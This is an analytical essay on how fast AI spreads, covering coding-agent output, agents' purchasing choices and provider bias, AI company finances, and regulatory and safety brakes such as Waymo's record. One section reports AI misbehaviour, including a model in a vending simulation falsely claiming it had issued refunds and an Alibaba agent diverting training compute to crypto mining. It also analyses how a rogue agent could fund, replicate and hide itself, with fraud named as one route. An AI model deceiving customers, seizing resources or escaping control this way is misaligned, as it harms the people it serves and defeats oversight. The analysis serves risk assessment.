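A firm that is trying out an agent has started to adopt it, but the firm's work may not have changed. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* found that 23 percent of respondents' organisations were expanding the use of an agent somewhere in the business and another 39 percent were experimenting. In any single business function, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10 percent were expanding one. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, before the models that made coding agents popular, so these percentages are probably out of date. The gap between trying an agent and using it throughout a firm may remain.

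Adoption has been much faster in programming. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31 percent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code changes the firm labelled AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent.

Tests can check much of a programmer's work automatically, and, as Patel points out, the code itself is a written record of most of what a new worker has to learn. Most office workers lack these advantages. A sales team, for example, may keep the equivalent knowledge in its members' heads. Adoption curves for coding agents are therefore likely to overestimate how fast agents in general will spread.

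Greater ability may not be enough to persuade people to delegate more to agents. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who already used coding agents what would make them willing to give the agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. A developer can reasonably refuse to let even an excellent agent work unsupervised on a customer database that has no backup.

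### Far more code, slightly more software

Even a firm that uses agents heavily may get much less from them than the amount of code suggests. A study by He and colleagues measured one company's output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The company's 802 developers submitted more than 196,000 between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

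The doubling in pull requests probably reflects more than an attempt to hit the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have doubled the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain from AI. It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month gives an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened for everybody at once, and could have come from better models, automated reviewing or something unrelated to AI.

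Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

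Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. To estimate the effect of AI, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

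| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180 percent more sets of changes but released only 30 percent more software. Part of the difference is stylistic, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. The rest arises at the steps where people still have to combine the pieces, review them and decide that a product is ready.

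Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage, so neither replaces the other well. If code and human work start with equal weight in the standard formula, tripling the code at one stage raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Beyond that, output can grow only as fast as human work.

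Developers released more new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where agents would do most of their installation work.

An elasticity of 0.25 describes how firms worked when the data were collected, and firms can change how they work. The company described by He and colleagues removed part of its bottleneck by letting AI approve AI's work. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of all changes. That is mildly reassuring, but the revert rate doesn't capture security holes or code that nobody will understand in three years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human review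 tends to fall as signs of automation increase in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. AI-assisted pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. The gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific people probably account for it.

### How much faster installation would move the curve

The same reasoning applies to installing an AI system. Suppose a firm takes 12 months to go from buying the system to using it routinely, with six months of technical work and then six of approvals, training and reorganisation. If agents do the technical work five times as fast, the total falls to 7.2 months. Even if they do it instantly, the firm still needs six months for the other steps.

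Saving five months on every installation moves the curve of routine use five months earlier but doesn't make it steeper, because firms still decide to buy at the same times. Installation work changes p, q or M in the Bass equation only if it changes which firms buy or when they buy.

Lower cost is the most likely way for that to happen, as in David's threshold model of the reaper. Suppose connecting AI to a firm's systems costs $100,000, the AI saves $2,000 per employee each year, and owners want their money back within two years. The firm then needs at least 25 employees. If half the cost is technical work and agents cut that half by 80 percent, the total falls to $60,000 and a firm with 15 employees can justify it. If agents could cut the whole cost by 80 percent, five employees would be enough. Most firms are small, so M could rise considerably, and small firms also need approval from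 fewer committees.

A feedback loop would require each installation to make the next one easier. This seems plausible within a firm. An agent that has organised one department's customer records has done much of the work for the next department, and staff who have used one agent need less training for another. The finding by He and colleagues that output rises with accumulated use is consistent with such a loop, although productive developers may simply use AI more. The loop looks weaker between firms, because a bank won't share its data connections with a rival, and the agent's developer needs only a modest number of customers to learn how to install it well. Agents' installation work will therefore probably increase how intensively firms use AI more than it increases the number of firms using it.

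### Agents as buyers

Agents make choices as well as doing the work. If a developer asks one to add a login page to a website without naming any software, the agent can write the code itself, download a free library of ready-made code or connect the site to a paid service. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that engineers used to weigh security, licences and maintenance before adding a library, while an agent may add one without mentioning it in its reply. They have published a plan for testing which settings change this behaviour, but no results yet.

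The choices can be very uniform. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Code with 810 requests across four new projects and 20 categories of software, without naming any product. Running on Claude Fable 5, Claude Code chose Stripe every time it picked a payment service and GitHub Actions every time it picked a tool for testing and releasing code. Amplifying sells such tests to software companies, so it benefits if they worry about the results.

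The same study found that newer models more often write their own code instead of using an existing product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11 percent of its choices and Fable 5 in 21 percent. When asked to add a cache, a temporary store that makes a program faster, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own, while Fable 5 did more than half the time. As agents improve, some software products could lose customers to code that an agent writes in a minute.

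None of the 20 categories was an AI service, so the study can't show whether agents choose their own developer's AI. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave 13 models 20 programming tasks that several companies' services could perform, including translation, file storage and running a language model. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, were the comparison group. If a Google model chose Google's services 60 percent of the time and the comparison models chose them 40 percent of the time, the Google model's bias would be 20 percentage points.

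Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own side when they wrote a single piece of code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. Seven of the ten were also tested as agents building a ten-file project, and all seven favoured their own side. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points in this test. When its first file used a Google service, Google's share in the later, unrelated files was about 90 percent. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias.

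Catal and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Google's models may have seen more of Google's documentation in training, without anyone intending a preference. The models tested are no longer the newest, and none were Anthropic's.

Like chatbots' brand preferences, this bias matters little for total AI adoption. It would matter more if agents added AI where ordinary code would work, because each such choice puts AI in a program that would otherwise not use it. Catal and colleagues' tasks all called for an outside service, so their results don't show whether agents do this. A researcher could give agents tasks in which AI is optional, such as sorting customer emails by department, and count how often they build in a language model when a short list of keywords would work as well.

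### When a human decision disappears

The Bass model assumes that people or organisations decide each adoption. This often holds even when an agent picks the service, because somebody made the decision earlier or for many purchases at once.

Written instructions can determine which option a coding agent chooses. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how coding agents choose between two equally good ways of writing the same feature. Left to themselves, four agents always had the same preference. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. A written instruction to depart from that code then worked in 59 of 60 trials, while an example without the instruction worked in 38 of 60. The trials concerned details such as how to name a field, and agents may treat the choice of a paid service differently. If the result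 does carry over, a manager could decide for every agent in the company by writing one sentence in an instruction file. Without such a rule, agents would follow the choices already made in the old code, which would tend to slow the spread of new tools inside established firms.

Requiring human approval keeps the decision with a person only if that person checks what they are approving. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or installing software, without looking closely.

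Paid services still offer some protection because somebody usually has to open an account. In one of Amplifying's tests, the agent built a simple login system itself instead of using a service called Supabase because, it said, Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It wrote the code so that the user could switch to Supabase later by replacing one file. The signup step left the purchase to a human, but giving the agents accounts and a budget would remove that step. The person who set the budget would still decide how much the agents could spend, but the agents would choose what to buy.

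A human decision has moved if somebody chose the rule, default or budget that produced the purchase, including an AI company that deliberately trained its model to prefer its own products. It has disappeared if the model's preference was an accident of training and nobody at the firm knew about the purchase or had to check it. Such purchases would hardly change a count of firms using AI, because the firm had already adopted AI when it took on the agent. But a sales forecast for a particular AI service could be badly wrong, since a few widely used models would determine the purchases instead of thousands of managers. A firm could find out how common this is by listing the AI services its software uses and asking who chose each one. The share of services for which nobody can say is currently unknown.

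## Testing whether AI brings in its own money and computing power

A coding agent that buys a software service usually spends its user's money. AI would fund its own spread only if the money also came from AI. It could come through companies that sell AI and spend the revenue on better models, or an AI system could obtain money, accounts and computing power itself. The first route already involves hundreds of billions of dollars, but people make the decision at every step. There is much less evidence that a system can fund itself, although that would depart further from the Bass model because nobody would have to choose to fund it.

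### From customers to chips and back

In the company loop, more use brings in more revenue, which leads to more investment in chips and researchers. That investment produces better models, which lead to more use. In the extended Bass equation, b covers the steps from use to better models and measures the extra yearly progress that each user causes. It was close to zero for persuasion, but it is higher here because each paying customer contributes to progress.

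Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show the first link in unusual detail. The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures come from *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

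| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Most of the increase since then seems to have come from existing customers. The filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which normally means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. If that applies to all of the earlier revenue, those customers account for about $12 billion of the latest $17 billion. A firm that raises its spending from $100,000 to $900,000 pays for a lot of new computing power without increasing N, the number of adopters. The money loop therefore depends more on how much each adopter spends than on N, and a forecaster who only counts users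 will miss most of it.

Revenue can also understate growth in use. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, so customers' use of Anthropic's models grew faster than their spending.

Anthropic's revenue has grown relative to its spending on computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter was worse because the company rented $5.0 billion of computing power on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Spending more can't immediately increase the supply of chips, memory or electricity when all three are scarce.

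The later links are less dependable. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so extra spending is a poor explanation for it, though Anthropic still had to pay for the computing power it used. A new model may also fail to attract customers. OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stagnated after it released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

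### Earnings and investors' money

In the third quarter, Anthropic's customers paid for 97 percent of its operating expenses, and nearly $2 billion of those expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Counting that pay, customers covered about 43 percent of OpenAI's expenses, and investors have to supply most of the rest. OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

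Anthropic's daily business may nearly pay for itself, but its planned expansion needs money from investors. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in May brought in $65 billion. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the listing the company had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion.

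Investors are funding Anthropic's future spending. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

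At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. To earn $2.08 for each dollar it pays, as it did in the second quarter, it would need revenue of about $145 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 33 percent every quarter, which is slower than the latest 47 percent but still exceptionally fast. The comparison is rough because some payments buy equipment that will last for years, and the company may also rent more computing power at short notice. If growth stopped, its existing cash could easily cover the first year's payments, but not the total due by 2030.

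OpenAI has made similar commitments with less revenue. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times the company's annualised revenue of $50 billion.

### What expectations add to the loop gain

Investors' money can change whether the loop sustains itself. In the third quarter, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, before share-based pay and the donation charge. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about $22 for every dollar of annualised revenue, and bought new shares worth about 5 percent of the total. If Anthropic's annual revenue rises by $1, its value rises in line with revenue, and it repeats the sale, investors will put in another $1.17.

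The loop gain is this new money multiplied by the yearly revenue that each dollar of computing produces.

| Revenue per dollar of computing | Gain from earnings alone | Gain with share sale |
|---|---|---|
| $0.69 (late 2025) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $2.08 (second quarter of 2026) | 0.3 | 2.7 |

These gains are only illustrative. The next dollar of computing may earn less than the average one, and no company can count on selling 5 percent of itself to enthusiastic investors every year. The earnings column is also too low, because Anthropic's profit is what remains after paying for research. If half of its computing budget counts as investment in better models, the 0.3 becomes 0.8.

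Even then, the gain from earnings alone is below 1, but investors' expectations can raise it well above 1. The gain is also lower for the industry than for one successful company, because some of Anthropic's new revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. And investors have been paying for free chatbots since 2022, so the baseline already includes much of the effect.

### How the loop can reverse

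Expectations can change much faster than earnings. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in the third quarter, but its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20 percent below its own target. It has been struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and its target valuation. Forlini reports that OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It still has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, so if investors refused to provide more, this would probably affect its plans for new data centres long before it affected ChatGPT.

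Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, particularly in a measure as loose as annualised revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI's figure combines income from active subscriptions with projected customer usage. Investors don't seem to have given up on AI as a whole. The day after the news broke, shares in the computing supplier CoreWeave fell 12 percent, but Anthropic's hardly moved and were still 45 percent above their offer price.

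A wider loss of confidence would be harder to contain because companies are counting on income that other companies have committed to pay them. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone. Tully found that 70 percent of Anthropic's largest computing contracts, by value, can't be cancelled. If demand fell short, Anthropic would owe the money whether or not it used the chips. If it couldn't pay, its suppliers would have less income to repay their own loans.

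Those loans are growing. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees predicted in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that AI companies would have to start borrowing to invest instead of using cash flow. They judged the risk to financial stability moderate, but warned that the boom depended on companies meeting high earnings expectations. By November, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that their potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy.

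A crash would slow investment in new models more than adoption of existing ones. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, the unused fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground and helped make internet service cheap. Idle AI chips could likewise lower prices for a while, although they become obsolete much sooner than cable. In the Bass equation, a crash would slow the growth of C, and p might even rise for a year or two. But companies that had been giving AI away at a loss would probably have to charge for it or show more advertising.

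According to Williams, either Anthropic's revenue keeps growing exponentially and covers its commitments, or demand for its products is nearing saturation and it struggles to pay. In both cases, people decide what to buy and what to lend, so the loop is of the same kind as those behind railways and electricity, though it may be larger.

### When an agent could pay its own way

The other route would be less familiar. An agent that rents its own computing power can expand unaided only if each unit of computing earns more than it costs, after losses and fees. Let

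R = (1 − d) × u × e × (1 − l) × (1 − f) / c.

c is the rent for one chip for an hour, e is what an hour of paid work earns, and u is the share of hours in which the agent has paid work. Clients take back a share l through refunds and rejected work, and platforms and payment companies take a share f in fees. The agent loses a share d of its money each month when companies close its accounts. R is the loop gain for each dollar spent on computing, so the agent can expand only if R is above 1.

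Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and an hour of paid work earns $6. That looks like an easy profit.

| Step | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Price of paid work | 6.00 |
| With paid work in 70 percent of hours | 4.20 |
| After clients reject or reclaim 25 percent | 3.15 |
| After fees of 10 percent | 2.84 |
| Rent | 3.00 |

The agent loses 16 cents an hour even if nobody closes its accounts. If it improves enough that clients reject only 10 percent of its work, it keeps $3.40 an hour, and R rises to 1.13. An agent that reinvested everything once a month would then double its computing power in five and a half months. But if it also lost 15 percent of its money each month to closed accounts, R would fall to 0.96 and the business would shrink. Close to break-even, reliability and keeping a bank account matter more than further gains in raw ability.

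Competition makes the condition harder to meet than the example suggests. If a widely available model could earn twice the cost of its computing, people would rent chips and run the same model for profit, which would lower the price of the work and raise the rent on chips. These people would also have legal identities and bank accounts, so their losses would be lower than the agent's. Cheaper computing doesn't solve this, because it lowers competitors' costs too. An agent could avoid competing with honest firms by turning to fraud or theft, but it would then face a higher d.

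### Agents in business

The best-known trial of an agent running a real business lost money at first. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

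In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers mostly stopped making losses, but their judgement was still unreliable. They were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The office shop was also a sheltered market because its customers worked for the model's developer, although some of them were trying to trick the model.

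Models do better in simulations. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It earned some of this by falsely telling customers that it had refunded them. Real customers could ask their card company for the money back, and the company could stop serving the shop. A tactic that raises e in a simulation could therefore raise l and d in practice.

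Agents can also attract money without running a business. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. It then promoted a cryptocurrency that somebody else had created, and the chatbot's holdings rose to more than $1 million on paper. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the accounts, and the project attracted money because it was novel, an advantage that would disappear if there were many such chatbots.

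Payment companies are removing some practical obstacles. Coinbase's x402 system, introduced in 2025, lets a website charge a program a small amount in digital dollars before answering its request. The program needs a funded wallet but no card or customer account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. This keeps a responsible person behind each purchase, which x402 does not require. Both systems make it easier for an agent to spend money, which is useful to firms that employ agents, but an agent still needs customers to cover its own costs.

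### The skills for self-replication

An agent that earned a surplus would still have to turn it into more working copies of itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the separate skills this requires with *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Its 20 families of tasks cover raising resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), copying a model to other computers and keeping the copies running. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 families. Models could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

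The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests use simplified, controlled settings, and a 60 percent success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of completing them all in sequence. If replication took four steps and an agent had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. An agent can attempt a test ten times with little consequence, but a failed attempt in the real world can use up money or alert a security team.

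None of these tests measures whether a copy can bring in enough money to cover its running costs. A system could pass all of them and still run out of money within a month, so they are evidence about replication rather than R.

At least one AI system has tried to obtain resources without being told to. A technical report on ROME, a model from a team at Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training. The team found the problem and tightened its controls. The incident is evidence that such behaviour can arise by accident in training, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have paid for the chips and electricity it used, which were Alibaba's.

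### Identity, contracts and other people's hardware

Banks and many cloud companies check who their customers are, some because they have to and others by choice. An agent can fill in the forms, but it has no legal identity of its own. It could use somebody else's, with or without permission, but would risk losing everything in the account if the company found out.

An AI agent acting on its own would also have trouble enforcing contracts. American law has accepted since the late 1990s that software can form a contract, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. An agent with no person or company behind it can't sue a client who refuses to pay. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software might get around this problem by controlling a limited liability company with no human members. The idea is largely untested, and somebody would have to set up the company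 first.

The agent also depends on hardware that it doesn't own. Most agents send requests to a model run by a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can cut them off by closing one account. An agent based on a model with downloadable weights avoids that, but the strongest such models need several expensive chips, and the owner of the data centre that houses the chips can switch them off. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, which makes them harder to find, but they are less able to earn money.

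In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), however, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of AI systems operating outside human control. They argued that such systems might earn a lot through fraud and could hide their computing from the authorities. The argument is strongest for agents much more capable than today's, because they would lose less to failed work and make fewer mistakes that exposed them. A person who lent the system an identity would also remove several of the obstacles, but the system's spread would then depend partly on that person's decision to help.

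No AI system has been publicly documented paying for its own computing for any length of time without people providing its accounts, customers or hardware. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful system would have reasons to look like an ordinary customer that rents chips and pays its bills on time. Surveys of how many people or firms use AI would not count it.

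## Checking the brakes of law, safety, supply and public resistance

An AI system that could pay for its own chips would still need someone to build the data centre and permission to do the work that earned the money. Brakes like these limit how much feedback loops can speed up adoption. One brake is the need to reorganise firms, and agents can already do part of that work. The brakes outside the firm are law and liability, the time it takes to gather safety evidence, physical supply, and resistance from the public and AI developers. Earlier products faced the same brakes, so typical values of p and q already include their average effect. A forecast needs to change only if a brake is stronger or weaker for AI than it was for those products.

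### Why rare failures take so long to rule out

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, and in 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that their products work. Testing takes years partly because the worst failures are rare, so testers have to observe a very large number of uses to see any.

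The same arithmetic applies to a driverless car. If it has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below F, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that driverless cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years with the same fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would cause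 about 124 deaths and driverless cars about 99, and a shorter trial could easily miss the difference by chance.

Testing on old records is faster but can mislead. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the tool against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88 percent of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

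Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this case to argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever errors could do serious harm. They collected about 50 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project's claim that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis is too strong. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different tool at five American hospitals and found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But hospitals had to use the tool for about two years to produce that evidence, and the study wasn't a randomised trial.

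### What Waymo's miles have established

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar city streets, and its figures imply the following counts.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
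| Airbag deployment | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo chose the method, but the method uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and Waymo publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

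Deaths are harder to assess. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three over this distance, and drivers no safer than average would have about a 5 percent chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be only borderline evidence of an improvement. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

The wait is getting shorter because Waymo has thousands of cars, while Kalra and Paddock assumed a hundred. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles up to March, so it added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it will double its total by late 2027. A larger fleet gathers evidence faster, and the evidence helps the company win permission for more cars. This feedback loop is slow because each step requires physical cars.

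The evidence also doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out because the company has driven too little on them. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the problem returned despite the company's corrections. After the November order, Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

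Earlier in the year, Waymo recalled thousands of cars for entering freeway construction zones. In November it issued two more recalls, one for a problem with closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo knew of no collisions from the closed-lane problem but was still working on a fix.

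A software company can send a fix to every car within days, but it can't know that the fix works until the cars have faced the same situation many more times. For example, Waymo finished installing an update in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were loading or unloading children. A year later, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Frequent updates also weaken the older evidence, since Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software.

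AI could loosen this brake mainly through simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. AI could generate millions of such tests. But a simulation tests only the situations that a person or model has included, and an engineer who had thought of a patrol car holding back freeway traffic would probably have prepared the self-driving car for it. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation, but still expected uncertainty to remain.

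### Professionals who didn't wait

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Besides its figure of 76 percent for doctors, it cites a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A doctor who wants a second look at a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot without the meetings and training that a sepsis tool requires. The essay also describes an xAI update that led the company's chatbot, Grok, to call itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly withdrew Grok, and people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

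This is a good reply when a professional reads the AI's answer before acting on it. A doctor still signs the prescription and a lawyer still answers to the judge, so each can decide how much evidence is enough. The reply is much weaker for a system that acts on its own, such as an alarm that monitors every patient or a driverless car, because nobody checks each decision. The brake therefore hardly affects how many people use AI, but it still limits which tasks they can hand over completely.

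Chatbots have also spread quickly among doctors partly because nobody records the bad suggestions that doctors accept from them. Michigan's researchers, by contrast, could count the sepsis cases that Epic's tool missed, because the hospital had recorded every alert. If such mistakes with chatbots turned out to be common, hospitals and insurers might impose the controls that individual doctors had bypassed.

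### Permits, liability and the rules themselves

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead to warn other traffic. Better engines could not have changed the legal limit, but a vote in Parliament in 1896 raised it to 14 miles an hour almost at once.

California's rules have delayed driverless vehicles through legal restrictions and requirements for test evidence. Manufacturers have to test with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy driverless trucks could not use the state's roads until the DMV changed its rules in April 2026. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks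 may soon end* attributes the delay partly to labour unions.

AI could speed up some of this process. The DMV published its draft truck rules in April 2025, took comments for 45 days and then for another 15, and approved the rules a year after the draft. Comment periods have a fixed length, but they took up only about two months of that year. Officials presumably spent much of the rest reading, drafting and revising, which AI can help with.

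Waymo's own expansion is a similar case. The DMV approved a larger service area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. Waymo also needed the state's utilities commission to accept an updated passenger safety plan, and applied in January. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan on August 14, 198 days later. Waymo took 107 of those days to submit a supplementary filing, and the commission took the other 91 to decide. Better drafting might have saved much of Waymo's 107 days. But if AI lets every company produce a long application overnight, officials will have more to read, so approvals will speed up only if agencies also use AI to review applications and trust the results.

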